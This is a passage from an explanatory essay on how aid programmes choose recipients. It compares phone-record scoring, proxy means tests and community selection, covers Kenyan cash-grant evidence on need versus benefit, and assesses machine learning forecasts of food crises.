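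The Afghan results also depend heavily on how need is defined. Interviewers had measured these families' consumption in detail, yet selecting the families with the lowest consumption missed 55 per cent of the ultra-poor, almost as many as selecting them by phone records did. Much of this error is disagreement between two reasonable definitions of need. A widow who depends on begging may meet the programme's criteria in a month when her household eats more than its neighbours. The phone model did badly when the researchers trained it to predict consumption or assets instead of ultra-poor status, perhaps because nearly everyone in these villages was poor.

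In Afghanistan, the phone method worked only if the programme also had a sensible rule for households without phones. The researchers measured how often the method ranked a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that was not ultra-poor, which a coin toss would do half the time. The method got this right 68 per cent of the time when they put households without phones first in line for aid, but only 51 per cent of the time when they put them last. Only 72 per cent of ultra-poor families owned a phone, compared with 88 per cent of others. Putting households without phones first would have wasted places in Cox's Bazar, where the 4 per cent of households without phones consumed slightly more than the rest.

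### Formulas and neighbours

Ordinary methods make large errors too. In 2018, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle simulated proxy means tests in several African countries for programmes that covered the poorest 20 or 40 per cent. Aiken and colleagues plotted these results alongside those of programmes in West and Central Africa and found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the share of households covered. The Bangladeshi test, which missed 48 per cent of the poorest fifth, was close to this trend. A government that uses a good proxy means test to find its poorest fifth should therefore expect the test to miss about half of it.

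Even that figure applies only to households that have answered the survey. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the median national registry covered 21 per cent of households, ranging from under 1 per cent in Belize to over 99 per cent in Argentina. If a programme considers only registered households, and the poor are as likely as others to be registered, a registry with the median coverage leaves out 79 per cent of the poor before any formula is applied. Registries that concentrate on poor districts leave out a smaller share.

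Community selection looks worst in the Bangladeshi table, but the researchers asked the meetings to pick the households with the lowest socioeconomic status, not the lowest consumption. The neighbours gave more weight to widowhood. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the meetings' choices were also only weakly related to people's own ratings of how poor they were. Neighbours who rated each other in private did somewhat better than the meetings, so some of what people know may get lost in public discussion.

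Studies elsewhere have mostly found the same order with a smaller gap. Aiken and colleagues report that in a field experiment in Indonesia (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), a proxy means test identified households with low consumption more accurately than community selection, while communities were more likely to choose households that reported low well-being. Aiken and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people may prefer to have their community choose, but they also cite a study from Niger in which communities saw this approach as less legitimate.

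Local leaders may also know about recent events that a formula does not capture. Researchers tested this in 180 Ethiopian communities by varying the budget and the rules that leaders had to follow. *Who gets what?*, a 2026 article from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that leaders with more discretion reached poorer households and households affected by conflict, which fixed rules were more likely to miss. When the researchers cut the budget, the leaders mostly kept the same households and paid each one less. Exclusion error would barely change after such a cut, because a family counts as reached however small the payment.

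### Accuracy against cost

Besides being fast, phone records cost almost nothing to use for each additional person scored. In Cox's Bazar, screening a household cost about $1.25 with a proxy means test and $2.33 with a community meeting. Elsewhere, the median cost of a proxy means test is about $4. Aiken and colleagues deducted these costs from the budget, simulated the payments and added up the benefits, counting each extra dollar as worth more to a poorer household. They expressed the total as a share of what free and perfect selection would achieve.

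In the Bangladeshi programme, the proxy means test achieved 58.5 per cent of this ideal, phone records 45.1, community meetings 38.8 and a lottery 32.6. In Togo, phone records did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1 against 65.7 per cent. The Togolese programme had about $24 per household screened and the Bangladeshi one about $50, so surveys took a larger share of Togo's budget. With surveys at $4 each, phone records were the better choice for budgets below about $15 per household screened on the Bangladeshi data and below about $51 on the Togolese data.

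This wide range weakens the case for any general rule. The Togolese data are also biased towards phone-based targeting, because they include only households that the researchers could match to phone records, whereas the Bangladeshi test kept unmatched households and ranked them last. The right balance between surveys and payments also depends on how a programme measures success. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated an Ethiopian programme that had surveyed 20 per cent of households and could pay 5 per cent of them. This balance was about right for reaching as many people below the poverty line as possible, but if the programme gave more weight to helping poorer people, it should have surveyed more and paid fewer people.

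### Scores that grow old

All these tests compare a score with a household's situation at about the time of the survey, but programmes often use the score for years. J-PAL notes that many governments rely on databases that are five to eight years old. In that time, families lose jobs, have children and recover from illness while their scores stay the same.

The 1,000-household programme from the first section, whose formula selects 180 of 300 poor households, shows how fast accuracy can fall. Suppose that each year a fifth of poor households escape poverty and the same number of non-poor households, chosen at random, fall into it. If the list of recipients never changes, exclusion error rises from 40 per cent to 49 after one year, 55 after two and 64 after five, and it approaches 70 per cent, the same as if recipients were chosen by lottery. Real lists should lose accuracy more slowly, because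 households just above the poverty line are the most likely to fall below it, and the formula has already selected many of them.

Phone-based scores can become outdated in two ways. A person's circumstances may change after the phone company supplies the records, and the link between phone use and poverty may change too, for instance when cheap data plans reach the countryside. New phone records solve the first problem, but the second requires a new survey. Aiken and colleagues tested both on 7,064 Togolese subscribers. They tried to identify the poorest people in 2020 using a model from 2018–19, first with new phone records and then with records from 2018–19. The share of selected people who were among the poorest fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over geographic selection. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21 per cent had not been on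 the network in 2019, so they could not be scored from the old records. The pandemic fell between the two dates and the surveys used different methods, so the loss might be smaller in a calmer period.

Frequent updates would help only if phone use responds to the changes that matter. J-PAL describes a 2026 study of four countries in which call and text records were better at estimating stable measures, such as asset wealth, than food security or mental health, which change faster. The same problem arises when judging a programme by its recipients' phone records. Surveys found that Novissi's payments improved food security, mental health and how people saw their own economic position. Phone records measure the first two least well, so an unchanged phone score would be weak evidence that a grant had failed or that a family had been unharmed by a price rise.

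### When people learn the rule

A score can also lose accuracy because people respond to it. If owning a television counts against a family, the family can hide it before the enumerator visits, or an official who wants to help can leave it off the form. Camacho and Conover (2011) documented manipulation of eligibility for social programmes in Colombia, but Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found little distortion from a proxy means test in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia.

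People can game phone-based rules in other ways. A programme that puts people without phones first, as in the more accurate Afghan simulation, gives phone owners a reason to hide their phones. A rule that selects the people who spend least on calls is easy to guess and satisfy, and Aiken and colleagues warn that it could invite gaming if a government used it repeatedly. GiveDirectly told residents of Mzuzu that longer calls and international calls go with higher spending, which also lets them work out which calls to avoid.

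A simple model shows when such behaviour spoils a ranking. Suppose that lowering some trait by one unit improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth w, and that lowering it by Δ units costs the applicant cΔ²/2 in trouble or money. The applicant gains most, on balance, by choosing

Δ = w/c

If c is the same for everyone, all applicants shift by the same amount and stay in the same order, so a programme with a fixed number of places selects the same people as before. The ranking becomes less accurate when c differs between applicants. For example, a day labourer who finds work by phone cannot stop calling, but a shopkeeper with two SIM cards can easily move her calls to the second one and then look poorer than the labourer.

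One response to gaming is to keep the rule secret, or to use a model too complex for anyone to work out how to beat. Aiken and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the public's demand for decisions that people can inspect, and a family that doesn't know why it was rejected has little basis for an appeal. Another response is to publish the rule but reduce the weight w on traits that some people can easily change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) developed machine learning rules meant to withstand manipulation even when people know them. In the model above, such a rule would rely less on call spending and more on traits that are hard to change, such as where a person lives. It would be somewhat less accurate on the day of the survey but would lose less accuracy once applicants understood it. But traits that are hard to change deliberately often change slowly in a crisis too,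 so a rule that resists gaming may also take longer to identify a family that has become poor.

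## Greatest need and greatest benefit

An agency that identified the poorest households without error and paid them first would still be assuming either that they gain most from the aid or that they should come first even if they don't. A randomised trial can test whether they gain most and, if they don't, measure how much total benefit is lost by putting them first.

### What the planner adds up

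Haushofer and colleagues describe a planner who has grants for some households but not all, and who wants to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ W(Y(0) + T × Δ)

The sum runs over all households. Y(0) is a household's outcome, such as consumption, without aid, Δ is the effect of the aid, and T is 1 if the household receives it and 0 otherwise. Aiding a household therefore adds W(Y(0) + Δ) − W(Y(0)) to the total, and the planner should choose the households with the largest difference. The full version also adds up outcomes over time and counts every member of a family.

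The function W sets how much the planner favours the poor. The researchers mainly use W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α, under which an extra dollar for someone who consumes y is worth e^(−αy). If α is zero, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. As α rises, a dollar for a poor person counts for more relative to a dollar for a richer one.

In an invented example, one person consumes $500 a year and would gain $100 from a grant, while another consumes $900 and would gain $160. The last two columns show the value of each grant, where one unit is the value of the first extra dollar to the poorer person.

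| α | Worth of a first extra dollar to the better-off person | Value of aiding the poorer | Value of aiding the better-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 160 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 | 95 | 99 |
| 0.002 | 0.45 | 91 | 62 |
| 0.0075 | 0.05 | 70 | 5 |

The better-off person comes first in the top two rows and the poorer person in the bottom two. When α is above zero, the planner has a dilemma only if effects differ.

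### Thousand-dollar grants in Kenya

To find out how much effects differ, Haushofer and colleagues used a GiveDirectly programme in Siaya County, a poor rural area of western Kenya. (One of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity.) They randomly assigned 653 villages to receive grants or not. Households qualified if they had a thatched roof rather than a metal one, as 35 to 40 per cent did. In the villages chosen for grants, every qualifying household received about $1,000 by mobile money, in three instalments over eight months. That was three quarters of what an average household spent in a year.

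The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, which interviewers surveyed before the grants and again 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start. The researchers used 16 traits recorded in the first survey, such as family size, livestock and meals eaten the day before, to predict how much each household would consume per person without a grant and how much a grant would raise its total consumption.

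The researchers made the second prediction with a causal forest. An ordinary decision tree splits households by their traits so that those in the same branch have similar outcomes. A tree in a causal forest is instead split to separate households with large effects from those with small ones. Within each branch, it estimates the effect by comparing households that received grants with households that did not. The forest averages the estimates from many such trees. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, the researchers divided the sample into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. They repeated this with 150 different divisions.

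They then marked the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption as most deprived, and the half with the largest predicted effects as most affected. Only 26 per cent of the most deprived half were also in the most affected half. In the working paper, the most deprived consumed $503 per person a year and the most affected $911, in dollars adjusted for local prices. But the grant raised annual household consumption by $405 among the most affected and by only $247 among the most deprived.

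The size of this gap is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval from the researchers' preferred method runs from $268 in favour of the most affected to $31 in favour of the most deprived, so it includes zero. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that the grant had the same effect on everyone's consumption, but could not reject it for assets or income, where the gaps between the two halves were also smaller.

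### How strongly a planner must favour the poorest

The working paper and the final article draw different conclusions from these predictions. The table shows which households the planner would choose for different values of α if there were grants for half of them.

| α | Share of most deprived chosen, working paper | Share of most deprived chosen, final | Share of most affected chosen, working paper | Share of most affected chosen, final |
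| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 29% | 54% | 92% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 35% | 91% | 81% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 36% | 96% | 79% | 29% |

According to the working paper, even a planner with a strong preference for the poor would choose mostly from the most affected half. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, reverses this result for the two largest values of α. Haushofer and colleagues conclude there that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

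That description fits the bottom rows. With α at 0.0075, a dollar to a person at the average of the most deprived half is worth about 21 times as much as one to a person at the average of the most affected half. With α at 0.001, roughly the value estimated from people's own attitudes to risk in a Nairobi experiment, it is worth 1.5 times as much. At that value, the planner would select substantial numbers of people from both halves.

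The result supports mixing the two criteria much more strongly than it supports switching from the most deprived to the most affected. Suppose the planner had to choose between the most deprived half and the most affected half, and counted equal percentage gains as equally good. Based on the groups' average consumption, gains and family sizes, choosing the most deprived would be only slightly better.

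### Large families and empty plates

Family size was the best predictor of both how deprived a household was and how much it gained from a grant. The most deprived households had three members on average, while those that gained the most had six. Larger families in these villages were better off per person, and they gained more from a grant, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

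GiveDirectly paid every household the same sum, so a person in a small family received about twice as much as a person in a large one. Dividing the average gains by average family size gives about $83 per person in the most deprived half and $67 in the most affected half, although the larger families gained more in total from the same grant. A programme that paid per person might face a different trade-off.

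The same distinction explains why food security gave a partly different result. The researchers had planned to use an index based on questions such as how many days adults or children had skipped meals. On this index, the most deprived gained slightly more than the most affected, though the difference was well within the margin of error. But skipped meals reflect how each person eats and do not add up across a family as spending does. When the researchers instead used the value of all the food a household ate, the most affected gained $131 a year and the most deprived $73, a difference also within the margin of error.

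Haushofer and colleagues consider total food the right measure because every grant cost the same. That is reasonable for a planner who wants the most additional food per dollar. An agency trying to stop people from going whole days without eating has good reason to prefer the index, on which need and benefit did not conflict.

### Simpler models find a bargain

Agencies usually build proxy means tests with linear regression, and they might try to predict effects the same way. One regression would predict a household's consumption with the grant, another would predict it without, and the difference would be the estimated effect. In the Kenyan data, this method did badly. With α at 0.001, the group chosen with regression had a predicted gain of $815 per household but gained $346. The group chosen with LASSO, a form of regression that limits the influence of weak predictors, had a predicted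 gain of $487 but gained $324. The group chosen with the causal forest gained $439.

Part of the problem is that the model estimates the grant's benefit by subtracting predicted consumption without aid from predicted consumption with it, so an error in the first prediction affects both rankings. If, by chance, a few widows in the villages without grants had an unusually bad year, the model would underestimate what widows consume without aid. Widows would then appear both poorer and more helped by the grant than they are. The regression placed 59 per cent of its most deprived half in its most affected half as well, so a planner who trusted it would have seen little need to choose between the two goals.

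The trade-off shows up clearly with only one of the three methods. In the groups formed by LASSO, the half predicted to be most affected gained $314 and the most deprived half gained $322. The method that does show it clearly was designed for the task, and the researchers measured gains on households that the model had not been trained on. Even so, an agency should want to see the result repeated in a second trial before building a programme on it.

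### Niger and Lebanon

A trial in Niger found no such trade-off. *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) describes how 318 villages in a national cash programme were randomly assigned one of three ways to choose recipients: community selection, a proxy means test, or a formula meant to find families short of food. The proxy means test selected the poorest households, which consumed 15 per cent less than those chosen by communities. These households also had the largest short-term gains in food security.

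The two trials differ in ways that could explain this. Niger's programme paid about $20 a month for two years, which a poor family is likely to spend on food, while a large sum in Kenya could buy livestock or goods for a shop. Premand and Schnitzer also measured food security, the outcome for which the conflict between need and benefit was weakest in Kenya. They compared three selection methods and did not look for the households with the largest effects, so a different list might have done better than any of the three.

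Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour (2024), in *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs*, report that United Nations agencies in Lebanon randomly assigned Syrian refugee households to one of four rules for dividing a fixed budget among 26 districts. The rules defined need by low spending, severe food insecurity, poor diet or a mixture of deprivations. Some districts' shares of the budget depended heavily on the rule. Zahle, a farming district where many refugees live in informal settlements and pay little or no rent, had 15.6 per cent of the refugees below the spending line but only 4.9 per cent of those who were food insecure, so its share varied threefold.

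About 65 per cent of households would have received the same amount under every rule. The researchers surveyed the others, whose aid depended on the rule, and found that the programme's effects did not differ substantially between rules. The exception was school enrolment, which rose only under the two rules based on consumption, by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Effects varied between districts, but the data that agencies normally hold were little help in predicting where the programme would work best. Altındağ and colleagues conclude that sending money where it would achieve most would require extensive knowledge of local markets and of what holds people back there. This is a serious practical objection to targeting by benefit, because even large differences in effects can depend on something that no registry records, such as whether a nearby employer is hiring.

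### Claims that do not depend on gain

Every version of the planner's sum allows a large enough gain for one person to outweigh another's greater need. Some people reject that trade because they think a destitute person's claim to help is no weaker if she would gain less from the money. In Kenya, widows made up 36 per cent of the most deprived half and 12 per cent of the half most affected by the grants. A widow with no other adult at home may gain little from a grant because nobody else can work the extra land or mind the stall. The same shortage of labour is part of why she is poor, so ranking her lower because of it penalises her twice.

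Haushofer and colleagues share some of this worry. They warn that paying the people on whom grants have the largest effects could deepen existing inequalities, since groups that face discrimination may be less able to make use of a grant. They suggest that such groups might need larger payments, longer support or other kinds of help. A small measured effect may mean that the aid was too little or the wrong kind, which is a reason to change the aid before excluding the person.

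People who miss out on aid because need always comes first are also poor. In Kenya, the half of households most affected by the grants lived on about $2.50 per person a day, compared with $1.40 for the most deprived. If a grant to a family of six does substantially more good than a grant to a family of three, the larger family also has a complaint when it is passed over.

One proposed compromise is to give cash to those who gain most from it and use other programmes to remove the barriers that hold back the most deprived. This works only if the other programmes exist. If an agency moves its cash first and then loses the rest of its budget, it no longer helps the most deprived.

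Public opinion also matters, because taxpayers and neighbours have to accept the list. Liu and colleagues observe that ranking by need can match popular ideas about who deserves help, but Haushofer and colleagues hope that voters might support programmes more if they knew the money was doing the most good. Haushofer and colleagues also estimated the weights that would explain how Indonesian villagers had ranked their neighbours for a small cash transfer. The villagers gave moderate extra weight to low consumption (α of about 0.0004), and 47 to 60 per cent more weight to households headed by widows than to other equally poor households. The estimate assumes that everyone would gain the same amount.

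In Kenya, weights of this kind changed the planner's choices only slightly. With α at 0.001, the share of the most deprived who received grants rose from 54 to 59 per cent. Some local leaders already consider benefit without a formula. Chiefs in Malawi tended to give subsidised farm inputs to households that would benefit more from them than the households a strict proxy means test would choose, according to a 2020 study by Basurto, Dupas and Robinson.

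### Learning who benefits

Evidence from other social programmes suggests that the people who gain most may be neither the neediest nor the best off. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid applications. In one year of the experiment, 37 per cent of students would have filed early without a reminder, and reminding everybody raised this by 6.4 percentage points on average.

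Reminders worked best on students with a middling chance of renewing. Targeting the students least likely to renew did worse than other ways of choosing, perhaps because a message cannot solve whatever keeps those students from applying. Athey and colleagues estimate that their preferred rule could achieve about 75 per cent of the total benefit by contacting half of the students. The rule combines the two kinds of model by predicting each student's chance of renewing, which is fairly easy, and then using the experiment to learn which range of chances marks the students who benefit most. An agency with too little data for a full causal forest could do something similar with a proxy means test score.

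Better estimates of effects could make aid much more beneficial. Sharma and Wilder found that real trials often contain too little data to learn who benefits, but they also simulated a more accurate estimator, which would give agencies knowledge that most of them lack. With it, targeting by effect consistently produced more welfare than targeting by risk, except when the planner cared so strongly about high-risk people that the size of the benefit hardly counted. This exception is similar to the one in the final Kenyan article.

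An agency that always aids the neediest will never learn how much its aid helps them, because it has no similar people without aid to compare them with. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, Wilder and Welle (2024) propose deciding partly by a lottery that gives needier people better odds. They calculate that this can often keep 90 per cent of the value of targeting the neediest, while measuring the aid's average effect with less than twice as many people as a standard randomised trial would need. However, some needy people who would have received aid under strict targeting will lose the draw. That is easier to justify when a programme already has far fewer places than people who qualify, as most aid programmes do.

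### When the outcome is survival

Little of the Kenyan result applies directly to famine. Families received the grants during steady growth, in villages with working markets, and had up to two years to turn the money into income. The most deprived were also people with low long-run consumption, who are not necessarily the closest to starvation. For example, a fisherman who had just lost his boat might have ranked among the better-off.

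When the outcome is survival, the people in greatest need can also differ from those who would benefit most, because a ration saves no life if the person would have lived without it or dies despite it. Suppose an agency has 100 rations for three groups of 100 people each (the numbers are invented).

| Group | Deaths without aid | Deaths with rations | Deaths with rations and medical care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
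| Short of food but healthy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Severely hungry | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Starving and already ill | 60 | 54 | 20 |

If the agency used a perfect forecast of deaths to allocate rations, it would send them to the third group, where they would save 6 people, instead of the second, where they would save 15. If it can also provide medical care, the third group should come first, because rations and care together would save 40 people there and 16 in the second group. Rations alone do little for the sickest people because they also need medical care. In Bengal, deaths peaked after the worst of the hunger, as epidemics spread, so food alone would have come too late for many.

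The planner's preference for the poor also matters less here. Income can be worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, but most people would count every life saved equally, and an agency that agrees would try to save as many lives as possible. Those who believe that the people in greatest danger have a special claim to aid would still disagree, as doctors do over triage.

These effects would be harder to estimate than those in Kenya. Deaths are rare outside the worst famines, so a trial would need very many people, and withholding food from a comparison group to measure deaths would be unethical. An agency can instead compare one kind of aid or one rule with another, as the agencies in Lebanon did without deliberately leaving any group unaided. Such a trial could show whether adding clinics to food deliveries saves more lives than sending more food.

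## Forecasting hunger and explaining it

An agency choosing between rations, cash and clinics must also decide where to send them, usually months before hunger peaks. For four decades, analysts have forecast hunger mainly by working out how poor families in each place will get their food. Machine learning can now produce similar forecasts more cheaply. It predicts fairly well which places will be hungry, but in the clearest test so far it missed most new crises, and it gives little guidance on their causes.

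### Five phases

Most of these forecasts use the IPC scale, whose phases are minimal hunger (1), stress (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) and famine (5). A household that is eating can still be in phase 3 if it gets food only by using up the assets it needs to make a living, for example by selling its plough oxen to buy grain.

An area is assigned the highest phase that at least 20 per cent of its people are in or above. If 12 per cent of a district's people are in phase 4 and another 10 per cent are in phase 3, the district is in phase 3, because 22 per cent are in phase 3 or worse but only 12 per cent are in phase 4. Famine has further conditions. O'Dell's *More Than 281 Million People Worldwide Face 'Acute Food Insecurity'* lists almost no food for a fifth of households, acute malnutrition above 30 per cent, and two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, which is 100 a day in a city of 500,000.

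In each country, a working group from United Nations agencies, charities and national institutions decides the phases, usually two to four times a year. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) describes how members compare surveys of what people eat and how they cope with shortages, add information on prices, fighting and markets, and debate in private until they agree. Donors and agencies use the results to direct about $6 billion of aid a year.

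### How analysts build a scenario

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States founded in 1985, uses the same phases but relies on its own analysts, who forecast up to eight months ahead. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* sets out eight steps. Analysts describe current conditions and write down their assumptions about factors such as rain, prices and fighting. They then work out separately how these would affect poor households' sources of income and food. After that, they assign phases to households and to the area, and list events that could overturn the forecast.

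The two middle steps depend on detailed knowledge of how people live. FEWS NET's *Livelihoods* describes maps of zones where people get food and income in similar ways, and surveys of what households in each zone eat, earn and spend. In an invented example, a poor herding family normally gets 20 per cent of its food from its own milk, 70 per cent from grain bought by selling goats, and 10 per cent from relatives. A drought halves the milk, cuts the price of a goat by a third and raises the price of grain by half. The family now gets only 44 per cent as much grain for each goat. If it sells its usual number of goats, it can get 10 + 31 + 10 = 51 per cent of the food it needs. Selling twice as many would raise this to 82 per cent but leave a smaller herd for next year.

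This is close to entitlement analysis in practice, although it counts gifts and expected aid, which Sen's definition leaves out. It also shows that prices account for 39 of the 49 points the family lost and milk for only 10, so an agency that replaced the milk would leave most of the gap.

The forecast's accuracy depends on its assumptions, and FEWS NET publishes a single "most likely" scenario. The system also depended heavily on one donor. According to *AI and Global Food Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the dismantling of the American aid agency in early 2025 badly disrupted FEWS NET's work. The disruption is one reason for the interest in automated forecasts.

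### Inputs, label, lead time and test

Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) used the usual method in *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*. Their inputs covered 213 areas of Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia and included rainfall, soil moisture, locust swarms, sea temperatures, maize and diesel prices, fighting and past hunger. The label was FEWS NET's estimate of the current phase, averaged over the people in each area. They built separate models for seven lead times (the gap between the latest input and the date being forecast), ranging from zero to 12 months. They trained the models on data from 2009 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2019 to 2022.

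The models explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in hunger three months ahead. They still depended on the analysts, whose latest estimate was often the most useful input. Accuracy dropped at four months, probably because the models could no longer use that estimate.

The World Food Programme's 2022 model instead estimated current hunger in places without a recent survey. It explained up to 81 per cent of the variation in the share of people with insufficient food consumption, but two yearly national figures, income per head and undernourishment, explained 66 per cent alone. Much of the model's explanatory power therefore came from differences between countries, which are little help in detecting that hunger in a particular province has worsened in recent months.

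Busker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balashankar and colleagues in which adding news articles improved predictions of food crises. The World Bank's ZeroHungerAI project uses language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of hunger. News articles may mention a closed border before any survey does, but coverage is likely to be thinnest where reporters cannot work safely.

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. The team, which included staff of the European Commission, the IPC and the United Nations, assembled monthly data on 80 countries from 2007 to 2024 and predicted whether each area would be in phase 3 or worse three, six and nine months later. Accuracy hardly fell at the longer lead times, but it varied greatly between countries, mostly according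 to how common crises were. The model did almost perfectly in Yemen and South Sudan, where most areas are usually in crisis, and poorly in Nigeria, despite more than 11,000 test observations there.

The Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* (2026) describes a model from IFPRI and its partners that covers 52 countries. In a test on data from 2025, which the researchers had excluded from training, the model identified 87 per cent of crises three months ahead, and about 70 per cent of its warnings were correct. For comparison, about half of the areas assessed in Machefer and colleagues' IPC data were in crisis. If the same was true in 2025, a forecast of crisis everywhere would have identified every crisis, and about half of its warnings would have been correct.

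Some systems have hardly been tested. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) presents weekly forecasts of the probability of crisis, emergency and famine in 43 countries 90 days ahead. Pedersen set the initial weights by judgment and has checked them only against four past emergencies. The system will publish a check of every forecast it makes, which should eventually provide better evidence.

### Why new crises are harder to predict

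Hunger tends to persist, so a forecast can score well without predicting any change. Suppose 50 of 100 districts are in crisis, and over the next four months 5 of them recover while 5 others fall into crisis. A forecast of no change would be right about 90 districts but miss all 5 new crises.

Simple rules of this kind are hard to beat. Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the accuracy of food security predictions by integrating conflict data*, tested several on FEWS NET's phases in Africa. Repeating the last phase was right 73.4 per cent of the time, and using the worse of the last two phases was right 78.8 per cent of the time. Their best machine learning model reached 76.3 per cent. They write that machine learning outperformed all the simple rules, but in their own results the second rule was more accurate.

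Busker and colleagues also tested their models on onsets, meaning moves from below phase 3 into phase 3 or worse. The table shows the share of onsets that the models and FEWS NET's analysts predicted up to three months ahead.

| Main livelihood in the area | Onsets, 2019–2022 | Predicted by the models | Predicted by FEWS NET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herding | 96 | 20% | Similar |
| Herding and farming | 22 | 20–50% | Similar |
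| Crop farming | 35 | None | 25–65% |

Together, the models correctly predicted roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the 153 onsets. The researchers suggest that the models did badly in crop-farming areas because they lacked good data on yields, while FEWS NET had crop monitoring and seasonal weather forecasts. The test was strict in that it counted a warning as wrong if the crisis began one period later than predicted, though an agency might still have found such a warning useful.

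In herding areas, the models gave a false alarm in about 5 per cent of the cases where no crisis began. Because new crises are uncommon, false alarms can still outnumber correct warnings. If a crisis begins in one case out of ten, 1,000 forecasts would include 20 correct warnings, 80 missed crises and 45 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the warnings would be right.

More data has not yet solved the problem. Machefer and colleagues also tried to predict emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and escalations into or within a crisis. Both were too rare to model reliably, making up less than 5 per cent of cases in half of the test periods. Their crisis models beat a no-change forecast in areas whose status varied over time, so they contain some information about turning points. But the high scores in recent studies mostly measure how well models identify where hunger is, which agencies often know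 already.

### What predicts hunger and what causes it

Researchers often explain a forecast with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. The inputs with the largest values are not necessarily the main causes of hunger. To test whether they match, Machefer and colleagues estimated causal effects separately and compared them with the SHAP values.

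For each factor, they compared the months when it was unusually bad for a given place with that place's other months. They used a causal graph to decide what else to adjust for. When they studied fighting, for example, they adjusted for the weather, which can affect both fighting and hunger. When they studied the weather, they did not adjust for fighting, because drought may cause hunger partly by causing fighting. The last column shows the estimated change in the chance that an area would be in phase 3 or worse three months later.

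| Factor | Weight in the forecasts | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of food prices | Highest | None detected |
| National index of disaster risk | Second highest | Could not be estimated |
| Low rainfall | High | +1.9 points |
| Conflict events, first database | Among the lowest | +1.7 points |
| Conflict events, second database | Among the lowest | +4.9 points |

Slow-changing factors help distinguish places that are usually hungry from places that usually are not. But estimating a factor's effect requires the factor to change, and the national risk index barely changes from month to month, so the lack of a measured effect does not show that the index is unimportant. A sudden local rise in food prices had an effect of 1 percentage point, although the general price level had none.

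These estimates are also less secure than the forecasts. Machefer and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away their results. With the IPC data, a factor that raised the likelihood of both the shock and the crisis by only 20 to 40 per cent could be enough. For instance, a government that cuts off a rebellious region might provoke fighting and cause hunger there. The claim that conflict is a primary cause also rests mainly on the second database, since the first gives an estimate for conflict no larger than the one for low rainfall.

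Even so, the comparison helps explain a puzzling result from Bertetti and colleagues. Adding data on conflict raised their model's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, from 74.8 to 76.3 per cent. This does not show that conflict matters little, because the model already had each area's past hunger phases, which reflect the war in a district that has been fighting for years. New wars are also rare. If fighting pushed 20 of 1,000 areas into crisis, a model that learned to predict every one of them would gain only 2 percentage points.

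Such an average can hide large errors, as it does for Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. War broke out there in November 2020 and appeared in the conflict data three months before FEWS NET's phases showed the crisis. Busker and colleagues' model included these data but still greatly underestimated the hunger that followed. No conflict of that size had occurred during the model's training period, and hunger had even fallen after some earlier attacks, such as the Mogadishu bombings of October 2017. A count of violent events cannot distinguish a bombing in a city with working markets from a war that closes roads and drives farmers off their land.

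### One forecast, several remedies

Four districts could all have the same forecast of phase 3 and need different kinds of help.

| Why people are hungry | What might help | What the agency should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harvest failed and traders cannot bring in enough grain | Food | Whether its own lorries can get through |
| Labourers lost their wages but shops are full | Cash | Whether shops can restock at current prices |
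| Herders' animals sell for little because buyers have left | Support for the livestock market | Whether buyers lack credit, fuel or safe roads |
| An armed group has closed the road | Negotiated access | Who controls the road and what they want |

An agency that chose among these remedies using SHAP values could easily choose badly. In Ukraine, Machefer and colleagues' forecasts relied most on farming and weather data, and the researchers connect this with wartime damage to farmland. Someone who saw only the SHAP values might have planned for a drought. In West Africa, economic conditions dominated the forecasts in 68 per cent of areas. That could justify a closer look at markets there, but it does not show that cash aid would work.

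Knowing the cause of the hunger is not enough to choose a remedy either. Machefer and colleagues describe conflict events as "actionable", but a food agency cannot usually stop a war, and they estimate how fighting affects hunger, not how any kind of aid does. In the last district in the table, the most useful forecast might be whether aid can get through by road. The World Food Programme (2025) has a tool, Conflict Forecast, meant to predict when fighting will keep aid from reaching people.

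### Errors in the official phases

Machine learning models that forecast hunger are trained on the IPC phases that analysts assign, so they also learn the analysts' mistakes. Lentz and colleagues examined nearly 10,000 IPC assessments in 33 countries from 2017 to 2023. An area is officially in crisis when at least 20 per cent of its people are in phase 3 or worse. They found 46 per cent more areas just below this threshold than expected from the rest of the distribution, and fewer than expected just above it.

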